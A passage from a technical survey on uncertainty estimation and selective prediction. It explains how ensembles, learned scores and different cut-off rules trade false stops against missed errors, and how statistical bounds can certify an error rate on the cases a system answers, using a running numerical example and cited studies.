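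The arithmetic of averages helps explain this. A single network can assign 99% to a wrong answer by accident. For five networks to average 99%, each must assign at least 95%, because the other four can contribute at most 100% each. Averaging therefore moves cases on which the networks disagree out of the most confident group. The ensemble's top probability already reflects this disagreement, as well as uncertainty that all members share. It still does not reveal errors that all members make with high confidence.

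The gain varies. In Sadib and colleagues' study, averaging reduced AURC by only about 4%, but it nearly halved the share of malignant nodules for which the triage rule advised against a biopsy, from 0.26% to 0.14%. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) tests models that answer questions about images. On the larger of two datasets, the best method was often an ensemble of models that each learn a distribution over their weights. Ensembling also narrowed the gaps between methods. Results on the smaller dataset were mixed.

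A November 2026 benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) tested selective prediction on ImageNet with a wider range of methods, using total uncertainty as the score wherever a method defined it. A single network was highly competitive. Some methods beat it, and how these built their ensembles seemed to matter more than how they represented uncertainty. Evidential networks consistently did worse than the single network.

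A deep ensemble had a clearer advantage over the single network at detecting images unlike anything in the training data, such as close-ups of textures. Hofman and colleagues scored images by epistemic uncertainty for this task. Disagreement may therefore be more useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs than for finding mistakes on familiar ones.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, found a similar pattern in ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. They compared seven kinds of model and chose for each the confidence or entropy score that worked best alongside doctors. At hospitals absent from the training data, the ensemble had the lowest AURC (0.079), compared with 0.092 for an ordinary network and 0.102 for dropout. At hospitals included in the training data, the ensemble (0.068) was about level with a method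 that samples networks from around one trained solution (0.067), and the ordinary network scored 0.079.

### Scores learned from labelled mistakes

With labelled cases, a designer can also train a second model to predict which answers are wrong, and use its prediction as the score. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) do this in *DEGRE* for ensembles of three and five networks. Their second model is a small network that takes the ensemble's top probability and a measure they describe as disagreement, or variance. In their formula, however, this measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Both inputs measure total uncertainty, and neither shows whether the members agree.

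They report that DEGRE reduces AURC by 68% on average over twelve medical imaging datasets, compared with the ensemble's top probability. They also tested dropout variance, a true disagreement score. In their detailed results for six datasets, dropout variance had a lower AURC than the ensemble's top probability in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

DEGRE's large gains are hard to explain on yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a head scan shows bleeding. With two classes, the top probability determines the entropy, so the second network receives the same information twice. It could improve the ranking only by rating some confident answers as riskier than less confident ones, or by starting from a different averaged prediction, which DEGRE allows by weighting the ensemble members unequally. On the head scans, AURC fell from 0.033 to 0.009 with five networks. But the published rejection rates imply a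 test set of about 30 images, and the ensemble got only about three wrong, so moving one or two images in the ranking could account for much of the change.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared a learned score with *semantic entropy*. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the entropy of the group sizes. This measures the total uncertainty of one model rather than disagreement between several. The learned score came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be correct. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three question sets, using about 150 test questions for each pairing of model and question set.

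Neither semantic entropy nor the probe was consistently better. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813), but a lower one for Qwen3 4B (0.844 against 0.888). Qwen often gave ten answers with the same meaning, whether they were right or wrong, so many errors had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe could still rank answers whose semantic entropy was zero.

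Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining entropy with the probe generally helps. The evidence is strong for the simplest entropy score they tested, which uses the probabilities of the words in one answer. Adding the probe raised its AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The evidence is weaker for semantic entropy. Adding the probe raised its AUROC in only 5 of the 12 combinations and improved its risk-coverage area in 7.

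### Equal AUROC, different errors

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer, wherever the two fall in the variance ranking. A system that needs a low error rate answers only the cases with the lowest variance, so its error rate depends on how many of those cases it gets wrong.

The running example has 1,000 cases, 900 right and 100 wrong. Two simplified scores, which can only be "low" or "high", sort these cases differently. Score A sorts them into the same two groups as the example's first cut-off. Score B puts fewer cases in the low group than Score A does, but all of them are right.

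| | Low: right | Low: wrong | High: right | High: wrong | AUROC | Error in the low group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 855 | 56 | 45 | 44 | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Score B | 351 | 0 | 549 | 100 | 0.695 | 0% |

For a score with two values, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the share of wrong cases that fall in the high group and the share of right cases that do. This difference is 44% − 5% = 39% for A and 100% − 61% = 39% for B.

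Score A can't keep the selective error below 1%, because even its low group has an error of 6.1%. With Score B, the system can answer 351 cases without a mistake. If the system has to answer 911 cases, Score A is better, because with Score B it would have to include 560 cases picked at random from the high group, which raises the selective error to about 9.5%.

AURC is 0.063 for A and 0.043 for B, so it ranks B as better, even for a designer who needs 91% coverage. Traub and colleagues recommend the area under the curve of joint error against coverage, but this is 0.032 for both scores because, at a fixed accuracy, it depends only on AUROC. A designer with an error target should instead compare the coverage each score allows at that target.

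Real scores show the same conflict. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that a higher AUROC does not always mean a larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve. In Phillips and colleagues' results for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, semantic entropy alone had a higher AUROC (0.811) than its combination with the probe (0.791). But the combination had the better risk-coverage curve. The area under that curve was 0.114 above that of a perfect ordering, compared with 0.132 for semantic entropy alone.

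Uncertainty measures with equal AUROC can also differ in how well their cut-offs work. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and the probe both had an AUROC of 0.752. Phillips and colleagues set cut-offs for target selective errors between 5% and 30%, then measured the error on new questions. The average gap between the target and measured error was 21.5 percentage points for semantic entropy and 7.4 for the probe. Because there were few test questions, the semantic entropy figure is very uncertain (standard deviation 14.9 points), and some of the difference may be due to chance.

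AUROC can also mislead in comparisons between models because it doesn't measure their accuracy. In Konuk and colleagues' tests at familiar hospitals, a method that jointly trains several networks to differ from one another had the highest AUROC of the seven methods (0.798) but the worst AURC (0.085). It was also the least accurate classifier by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. An ordinary network had the lowest AUROC (0.727) but a better AURC (0.079).

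## How cut-offs are usually picked and what error rates follow

Someone has to choose the uncertainty score above which the system abstains. Common choices are a round number, a multiple of the typical score, a percentile, and the point that maximises some summary of performance. A percentile fixes either coverage or the false-stop rate, depending on which cases it is computed from. Most of the other methods fix no rate, and none of them fixes the missed-stop rate.

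To compare them, suppose that the natural logarithm of the variance in the running example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 for answers the model gets right and 1.5 for answers it gets wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. The example's cut-off is a log-variance of 1.645, or a variance of 5.2. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

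- false-stop rate = 1 − Φ(1.645) = 5%;
- missed-stop rate = Φ(1.645 − 1.5) = 56%.

Suppose an engineer retrains the model and every variance doubles, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to every log-variance. The predictions and their ranking by uncertainty stay the same, but the model abstains much more often at the old cut-off. Halving the variances has the opposite effect.

| Variances after retraining | False-stop rate | Missed-stop rate | Coverage | Selective error |
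|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 56% | 91% | 6.1% |
| Doubled | 17% | 29% | 78% | 3.8% |
| Halved | 1% | 80% | 97% | 8.2% |

Changes of this size can have ordinary causes. In Young's linear model, increasing the standard deviation of the starting weights by 41% doubles the variance.

### Why designers settle for rules of thumb

Estimating a missed-stop rate requires cases that the model gets wrong, and a good model produces few of them. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an ensemble of ten networks to drive a simulated truck on a highway. The ensemble soon completed all 100 test episodes without a collision. Those episodes show how the uncertainty score behaves when driving goes well, but without any crashes, they can't be used to estimate how many a cut-off would miss.

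It is also often unclear how much harm each of the two errors does. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends that the cut-off for falling back on a default policy reflect the operator's preferred balance between performance and risk, but leaves the value for any particular system to be determined empirically.

Benchmarks often let researchers avoid choosing a cut-off. In *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024) used the area under a curve of performance against abstention rate to compare ways for a search system to withhold its results. In *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024) propose judging an uncertainty score by the accuracy it allows at a target rejection rate, or by how closely its ranking tracks accuracy.

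### Round numbers and tuned settings

In imitation learning, a novice policy learns to control a robot by copying an expert. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, represent the novice as an ensemble and let it act only if the variance of its proposed actions is at most χ and their average is close enough to the expert's action. On a simulated running robot, they tried values of χ from 0.02 to 0.5 and found a trade-off between how well the novice and expert performed together during training and how well the novice learned to act alone. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing χ. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses this pair of cut-offs as its baseline.

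For a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, Menda and colleagues did fix a rate by adjusting χ before each episode until the novice had control in a preset share of all possible states. The pendulum's state is only two numbers, so they could check this on a grid of states. They consider this approach intractable for more complex problems.

Hoel and colleagues chose their cut-off from the scores in ordinary traffic. An action's score is the standard deviation of the ensemble's value estimates for it, divided by their mean. The score settled at around 0.01 in the test episodes, with little spread, so they set the cut-off at 0.02. If every action's score exceeds the cut-off, the truck brakes hard.

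This worked in the unfamiliar situations Hoel and colleagues describe. Oncoming vehicles, which never appeared in training, raised the score above 0.2. In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. Changing lanes scored above 0.025 and braking gently scored about 0.015, so the truck stayed in its lane, while an ordinary single network changed lanes and caused a collision. But the margins were narrow, and a cut-off of 0.01 would have ruled out gentle braking too.

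A rule such as "twice the normal level" gives different error rates for different models. In the running example, a cut-off at twice the typical standard deviation of right answers, which is four times their typical variance, gives 8% false stops and 45% missed stops. If the log-variances of right answers were less spread out, the same rule would stop fewer of them.

Some cut-offs have a clear meaning but no known error rate. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (2024) gives a language model five versions of a question and calculates the entropy of the answers. The looser of its two rules abstains when the entropy exceeds that of a 3–1–1 split (0.95 nats), and the stricter one when it exceeds that of a 3–2 split (0.67 nats). Neither cut-off indicates how often the majority answer is wrong.

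According to *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014), earlier robot-learning systems with confidence thresholds all used one manually selected value. Such a value can trigger needless requests for help in some situations and allow unreliable decisions in others, so the paper calculates a separate threshold for each decision boundary.

*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, by Eilers, Burton and colleagues, addresses another cause of false stops: the members of an ensemble may disagree because several actions are equally good, for instance when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. The researchers therefore subtract the uncertainty in the most similar familiar situation, so that only the excess counts. This amounts to raising the cut-off wherever good alternatives exist, but someone still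 has to choose how much excess to permit.

Even when another part of a system has a formal guarantee, someone still has to choose the cut-off. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (2024) uses a conformal method to put intervals around predicted robot actions, then flags states where the intervals are wide. It tunes the width cut-off separately for each task, because a guarantee that the intervals contain the right action does not determine how wide is too wide.

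### Multiples of the spread and the largest score

*MOReL* (2020) trains control policies on recorded data by letting them practise in a simulator built from four learned models. The score for each step is the largest distance between any two models' predictions. A practice run ends with a heavy penalty when the score exceeds

mean + β × standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation come from the recorded data. This cut-off limits practice during training rather than answers in use, but a designer could apply the same formula to abstention. MOReL's designers tune β in steps of 5, from zero up to the value at which the cut-off equals the largest disagreement in the data.

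The largest past score is an extremely permissive cut-off. If 1,000 past scores and a new one are exchangeable and have no ties, the new score is the highest with probability 1/1,001, so the system abstains on about one case in 1,000. In the running example, about 99 of the 100 errors get through even if every abstention falls on an error. Adding past data makes the rule more permissive, because the maximum can rise but not fall. MOReL takes its scores from its models' training data, where disagreement is usually lower, so new cases may exceed the maximum more often than this calculation implies.

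Smaller multiples are hard to interpret because variances are rarely normally distributed. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, variances have a long upper tail, and a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean variance of right answers gives 3.7% false stops and 61% missed stops. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the only guarantee is that at most 1/(1 + k²) of cases lie more than k standard deviations above the mean, which is 20% for k = 2.

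The cut-off also depends on which cases go into the mean. If the designer includes all 1,000 cases, the large variances of some wrong answers raise both the mean and the standard deviation. With k = 2, the false-stop rate falls to 1% and the missed-stop rate rises to 80%. The rule becomes more lenient as the model gets worse. If the model got 300 cases wrong instead of 100, the cut-off would rise again and 90% of the errors would get through.

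The choice of multiplier can drastically change the stop rate. In the example, β = 0 stops 27% of all cases, while β = 5, the next value on MOReL's grid, stops 0.6%. This kind of cut-off is better than a round number in one respect, because it adjusts to the scale of the scores. If every variance doubles and the designer recalculates the mean and standard deviation, the cut-off doubles too and the stop rates stay the same.

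### Percentiles and review budgets

Setting the cut-off at a percentile of all uncertainty scores fixes coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, applied dropout to a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They ranked the images by the standard deviation of the dropout predictions and simulated sending the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 30% to a doctor. With 20% referred, accuracy on the remaining images was about 90%, compared with about 87% on all images.

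By these figures, the network gets about 13 of every 100 images wrong. It keeps 80 images, about 8 of them wrong, so the missed-stop rate is roughly six in ten errors. Referring 20 images at random would have missed about eight in ten. The referral share alone determines neither the missed-stop rate nor the error rate among the images kept.

Sending a fixed share of cases to review is reasonable when the number of available reviewers is the constraint, but the missed-stop rate then depends on how many errors the model makes. In the running example, sending 10% of cases to review gives a missed-stop rate of 53%. Suppose the model's error rate doubles to 20% while the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same. Reviewers still see 10% of cases, but the missed-stop rate rises to 63%, and the number of errors let through rises from 53 to 126 per 1,000 cases.

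*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) derives cut-offs from a budget of this kind. A supervisor sets the share of time steps, α, at which a robot may ask for help. The robot has two scores, the variance of an ensemble's proposed actions and an estimate of the risk that it will fail at the task. The risk score is meant to catch situations that are familiar but still difficult, such as placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the others. Each cut-off is the (1 − α) quantile of its score over the states the robot has visited.

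The robot asks for help when either score exceeds its cut-off, so the combined rule can exceed the budget. With α = 10%, each cut-off alone would flag 10% of past states, and together they flag between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. To avoid frequent switching, Hoque and colleagues return control to the robot only once the risk falls below a stricter cut-off, the median risk over past states.

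Setting the cut-off at a percentile of the scores of correct cases fixes the false-stop rate instead. *VLA Handover* (2026) describes a robot that runs a small model on board and can hand control to a larger model on a server. The paper adopts FIPER, which calibrates its cut-offs on successful runs only. One version takes the highest score in each run and sets the cut-off at the (1 − δ) quantile of these maxima, which limits the probability of an alert in a new successful run to δ. Using the maximum accounts for the many chances of a false alarm in each run.

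This recipe needs no examples of failure, which makes it attractive for reliable systems, but it cannot estimate the missed-stop rate because it uses only right answers. In the running example, a cut-off at the 95th percentile of right answers always gives 5% false stops. If the mean log-variance of wrong answers were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the missed-stop rate would be 87% instead of 56%, and if it were 3, the rate would be 9%. A designer who calibrated only on right answers would choose the same cut-off in all three cases.

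### Searching for the best point on labelled cases

With labelled mistakes, a designer can calculate both stop rates at every cut-off and look for the best compromise. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sweeps the threshold for human review in this way. Two standard criteria for the best point are

- *Youden's index*, the share of wrong cases that the system stops minus the false-stop rate;
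- *F1*, which is 2 × (wrong cases stopped) / (all cases stopped + all wrong cases).

In the running example, Youden's index is highest at a log-variance of 0.75, where the false-stop and missed-stop rates are both 23%. F1 is highest at about 1.45, with 7% false stops and 48% missed stops. Unlike Youden's index, F1 depends on how many cases the model gets wrong. If the model got 300 of the 1,000 cases wrong, F1 would be highest at a cut-off with 19% false stops and 26% missed stops.

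A designer may use Youden's index without intending to. *Introspective Visuomotor Control* (2021) describes a robot that switches to a recovery mode when its uncertainty is high. Its designers choose the cut-off that maximises the overall success rate, assuming that runs succeed after recovery as often as runs do on average. Out of R successful and W failed runs, suppose a cut-off stops A that would have succeeded and B that would have failed. The expected gain in successes is

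(A + B) × R/(R + W) − A = RW/(R + W) × (B/W − A/R).

The last bracketed term is Youden's index, so both criteria pick the same cut-off. In the running example, that cut-off would raise the number of successes from 900 to about 949. If recovery works less well on the runs where the robot gets into trouble, the best cut-off is higher.

FIPER uses a related criterion to choose between versions of its rule. The criterion averages the share of failures detected, reduced for late detection, with one minus the false-stop rate. If every detection came at the start of a run, it would be equivalent to Youden's index.

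In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) based the cut-off on human judgement instead. A driver took over from a learning system whenever its driving looked unsafe, and the researchers recorded the ensemble's doubt, a summary of its variance, at each takeover. They set the cut-off to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the collision rate per metre was 12 times lower when the car started below the cut-off than when it started above it. The cut-off was also near-optimal for telling free road from obstacles and off-road areas, but raising it by a fairly small factor caused dangerous areas to count as safe.

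Setting the cut-off at the average variance of the failures does not control the missed-stop rate either, because some failures always fall below that average. In the running example, the wrong answers have an average variance of 7.4. A few very large values pull this average up, so a cut-off at 7.4 misses 69% of the errors.

Reporting only one of the two stop rates can make a cut-off look better than it is. *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning* compared uncertainty measures for outlines of throat tumours on scans. One measure flagged 92% of the inaccurate outlines, a missed-stop rate of 8%. But it had the worst overall agreement between flags and accuracy (0.582, against 0.866 for the best measure), probably because it also flagged many accurate outlines.

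### Deriving the cut-off from costs

Chow showed in 1970 that the best cut-off follows directly from the costs if the true probability of error is known for every case. Let p(x) be the probability that the answer to x is wrong. A wrong answer that gets through costs c_e, abstaining costs c_r, and a right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is then p(x) × c_e, so the system should abstain when

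p(x) > c_r / c_e.

If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the system should abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds 10%. This rule gives the lowest average cost because the system takes the option with the lower expected cost in every case. It assumes that costs do not vary between cases and that a reviewer is always available.

In the running example, Bayes' rule gives the probability of error at log-variance z as

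p = 1 / (1 + 9 × e^(1.125 − 1.5z)).

The 9 is the ratio of right to wrong answers, and the exponential is the ratio of the two normal densities. At z = 0.75 the exponential equals 1 and p is 10%. Suppose each review counts as a loss of 1 and each error as a loss of 10. Answering every case would give a total loss of 1,000, and so would reviewing every case. The original cut-off leads to 89 reviews and 56 errors, for a loss of 649, whereas Chow's cut-off leads to about 281 reviews and 23 errors, for a loss of about 508.

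The formula also works in reverse, because every cut-off is optimal for some ratio of losses, whether or not its designer had one in mind. The last column of this table gives that ratio for the running example.

| Cut-off | Rate fixed in advance | False-stop rate | Missed-stop rate | Coverage | Cheapest if one error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the typical variance | None | 8% | 45% | 87% | 4.5 reviews |
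| Largest of 1,000 scores | Coverage, near 100% | Under 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% | 1.1 reviews |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations, all cases | None | 1% | 80% | 97% | 1.8 reviews |
| Review of the top 10% | Coverage | 6% | 53% | 90% | 3.6 reviews |
| 95th percentile of right answers | False-stop rate | 5% | 56% | 91% | 3.4 reviews |
| Best F1 | None | 7% | 48% | 88% | 4.2 reviews |
| Best Youden's index | None | 23% | 23% | 72% | 10 reviews |

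The largest-score rule makes sense only if an error is barely worse than a review, which is unlikely in medicine or driving. Youden's index implies that one error is as bad as 1/e reviews, where e is the model's error rate. For a model that errs on 1% of cases, that is 100 reviews, and few designers who use the index would have chosen that figure deliberately.

### A limit on one error in place of costs

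In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) start from the same two costs but consider them hard to define, so they ask the user for a limit on one type of error instead. Their system finds objects in images of road traffic and deletes detections with high uncertainty. Nobody checks the deleted detections, so a false stop means the car misses a real object.

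The user can, for example, allow a loss of at most 5% of correct detections. An algorithm then traces the ROC curve on labelled images and picks the cut-off that removes the most false detections within this limit. Alternatively, the user can require the cut-off to remove 95% of false detections, and the algorithm minimises the loss of correct ones. The second option limits missed stops, at least on the labelled images.

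With a limit of 5% on lost correct detections, the results varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | False detections removed | Missed-stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 72% | 28% |
| BDD100K | 38% | 62% |
| CODA, a collection of unusual situations | 46% | 54% |

Reducing the permitted loss from 5% to 2% roughly halved the number of false detections removed. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues took these results from the same curves that determine the cut-offs, so the limit holds for the labelled images but is only an estimate for new ones. They also searched for the best weighted combination of scores on the same images, which can make the results look better than they would on new data.

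The search gave almost no weight to dropout variance. The best combination used the entropy of the predicted classes and the noise the network predicts for each box's position. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest that noisy images, rather than a shortage of training images, cause most of the false detections.

They also work out when deleting detections improves the detector. Precision, the share of remaining detections that are correct, improves if the rule removes a larger share of false detections than of correct ones. The detector's F1 also counts overlooked objects and is harder to improve. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the running example are detections and the detector initially overlooks nothing. The 5% cut-off deletes 44 false detections and 45 correct ones. Precision rises from 90% to 93.9%, but F1 falls from 94.7% to 94.4%.

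### Recalibrating the variance first

A designer who knows the costs still cannot apply Chow's rule directly to a variance, because a variance is not a probability of error. It has units, it can exceed 1, and its meaning changes between models. In the running example, a variance of 5.2 corresponds to a 30% probability of error. If retraining doubles every variance, 5.2 corresponds to 13%, and if retraining halves them, it corresponds to 55%. If the scale stays the same but the model gets 300 of the 1,000 cases wrong, 5.2 corresponds to 62%.

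A designer can use labelled cases to convert the variance into an estimated probability of error. A common method is *isotonic regression*, which fits the best curve that never decreases as the variance rises. Suppose a designer sorts 1,000 labelled cases by variance into four equal groups, with error rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 28% from lowest variance to highest. The error rate falls between the second and third groups, so the method pools them and assigns 5% to both. If one error is as bad as ten reviews, the system should abstain when the probability of error exceeds 10%, which here means only in the fourth group.

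Recalibration removes the arbitrary scale if the designer repeats it after each retraining. It also separates the probabilities from the costs, so if reviews become more expensive, the designer can change the cut-off without collecting new labels.

Recalibration does not improve the ranking, however. A curve that never decreases can create ties but cannot move a case with a higher variance below one with a lower variance, so the trade-off between false stops and missed stops stays the same. In the extreme, when the score is the same for every input, recalibration correctly assigns every case in the running example a 10% probability of error, and Chow's rule then either answers all of them or stops all of them.

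Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues got large gains from processing the scores before setting a cut-off. With unprocessed scores, they could remove at most 15% of false detections on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K while losing 5% of correct detections. They then fitted separate curves for different classes and box coordinates, and divided the position uncertainty by the size of the box, which helped most. Unlike a single curve, these steps can change the order of the detections.

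Even a perfectly recalibrated variance gives only the average error rate among cases with similar variance. Where that average is 10%, half the cases might have a 1% probability of error and the other half 19%. If an error is ten times as bad as a review, a system applying Chow's rule to the true probabilities would answer the first half and send the second half to review, but a system that has only the recalibrated variance must treat them all alike.

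The estimated curve is also uncertain near Chow's cut-off, where its accuracy matters most. Of 1,000 labelled cases in the running example, only about 60 have a log-variance within 0.1 of the cut-off, and the model gets about 6 of those wrong. An error rate estimated from these 60 cases has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a true rate of 10% could easily be estimated as 6% or 14%.

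Finally, Chow's rule minimises cost but does not limit any error rate. If an error costs as much as three reviews instead of ten, the cut-off with the lowest cost in the running example lets through 60% of the errors. A designer who has promised to let through at most 25% would need a different rule, even if they knew the true probabilities.

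## Bounding the error among answered cases with high probability

Suppose a designer has promised that at most 5% of a system's answers will be wrong. Choosing the most permissive threshold with a selective error of at most 5% on the calibration set often fails to keep that promise, because trying every threshold tends to select one that looks better than it is. The usual fix is to compare the 5% target with a statistical upper bound on the error instead of the observed error, and to make that bound stricter to allow for the number of thresholds tried.

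### Thresholds that pass by luck

Suppose a threshold has a true selective error of 10%, and the system answers 50 calibration cases with it. The threshold seems to meet a 5% target if at most 2 of the 50 answers are wrong. The probability of this is

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 11%.

If the designer tested ten such thresholds, each on its own 50 cases, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would pass. Thresholds tried on a single calibration set share many of their cases, so this chance rises more slowly as the designer tries more of them.

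In an extreme case, a model is wrong 10% of the time and its uncertainty score carries no information about which answers are wrong. Every threshold then has a true error rate of 10%, so none meets a 5% target. But the model gets the lowest-scoring calibration case right 90% of the time, and when it does, a threshold that answers only that case shows no errors. At least 90% of the time, a search over every observed score will therefore find a threshold that appears to meet the target.

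Even with a good score, the search ends close to the point where the observed error crosses the target, and the true error there is about as likely to be above the target as below it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured this with language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The judge abstains when its confidence is low, and an answer counts as wrong if most human annotators disagree with it. They repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of each dataset and recorded how often agreement on the test cases reached the target. The untested thresholds in this table were set with GPT-4 as the judge.

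| Dataset | Target agreement | Untested threshold: coverage | Target met | With testing: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot replies) | 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot replies) | 80% | 42.9% | 56.5% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The tested thresholds, which used upper bounds with δ = 10%, met the target in just over 90% of the splits, compared with about half for the untested ones. Coverage was similar, but the tested system also tried two cheaper judges before GPT-4, so the comparison does not show how much testing alone reduced coverage.

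### From an observed error to an upper bound

The repaired procedure has five steps:

1. Before looking at any calibration labels, fix K candidate thresholds, the target α and the failure probability δ.
2. For each threshold, count the n calibration cases that the system answers and the k that it gets wrong.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective error with confidence 1 − δ/K.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most α.
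5. If no threshold passes, abstain on every case.

The standard choice for step 3 is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. If the threshold is fixed and the calibration cases are independent draws, each answered case is wrong with the same probability, the true selective error R(t). The number of errors k then has a binomial distribution. At confidence 1 − δ, the bound is the error rate b at which a count of k or fewer would have probability exactly δ:

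Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

If the true error rate were higher than b, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ. The bound therefore falls below the true rate for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets, however small n is.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simpler bound:

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The second term is the same whether the observed error is 1% or 50%, although observed error rates vary much less from sample to sample when the true rate is near zero. In the running example, the system answers 911 cases and gets 56 wrong, an observed error of 6.1%. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 7.6% and the Hoeffding bound is 10.2%. When each answer is either right or wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound is never looser than the Hoeffding bound, because Clopper–Pearson computes exactly a probability that Hoeffding's inequality overestimates.

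Dividing δ by K is the *Bonferroni correction*. Each of the K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, so all K hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, however much the sets of answered cases overlap. The designer can therefore choose among the passing thresholds by any criterion.

The next table applies this to the running example, with normally distributed log-variances as before. The designer has fixed 20 cut-offs in advance, at log-variances from −1 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25, and δ is 5%. The counts are rounded averages, and those from a real calibration set would vary around them.

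| Log-variance cut-off | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Clopper–Pearson, one threshold | Clopper–Pearson, corrected for 20 | Hoeffding, corrected for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 457 | 7 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 638 | 16 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.75 | 719 | 23 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 788 | 31 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| 1.25 | 845 | 40 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 10.7% |

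With a 5% target, a search on observed error would choose a cut-off of 1.25, while the corrected Clopper–Pearson bound allows only 0.5. Using the bound lowers coverage from 85% to 64% and raises the false-stop rate from 11% to 31%, but it protects against calibration sets whose observed error is low by chance. For example, the next cut-off on the grid after 1.25 is 1.5, which has a true selective error of 5.6%, but its observed error would be 5% or less in about 21% of calibration sets.

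With 1,000 calibration cases, the corrected Hoeffding bound could not certify a 5% error rate even if the system answered every case correctly, because the bound's second term alone would be 5.5%.

### How many answered cases a certificate needs

The smallest useful calibration set is one in which the system makes no mistakes on the cases it answers. The Clopper–Pearson condition then simplifies to (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ/K, or

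n ≥ ln(K/δ) / −ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, this gives the following minimum numbers of answered cases without an error:

- 59 to certify a selective error of 5% at a single threshold;
- 117 to certify 5% when correcting for 20 thresholds;
- 299 to certify 1% at a single threshold.

The number of answered cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, but it roughly doubles when the target error rate is halved. It also rises with each mistake. For a 5% target at one threshold, the system needs 93 answered cases if it gets one wrong, 124 if it gets two wrong and 208 if it gets five wrong. The gap between the true error rate and the target matters most. A threshold with a true error rate of 2.5% needs about 210 answered cases to have an even chance of passing, while one with a true error rate of 4% needs about 1,300.

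Only answered cases count, so a system that answers one case in ten needs ten times as many labels. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. Their system answers a maths problem only if the proof checker Lean has accepted a formal version of the answer and the evidence passes three cut-offs. They fixed 125 combinations of cut-offs and tried to certify an error of at most 15% with 151 calibration problems, but the Bonferroni procedure failed on all 20 random partitions of the data.

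This is because, by the formula, testing 125 combinations requires at least 49 answers without an error, but the selected rules accepted only about 21% of problems, or around 32 of the 151. The other procedure chose one combination on a separate development set and tested it once on the calibration set, which requires only 19 answers without an error. It succeeded on 12 of the 20 partitions. With a better tool for translating problems into Lean, the system could answer about 48% of problems, and the Bonferroni procedure succeeded on 17 of 20 partitions.

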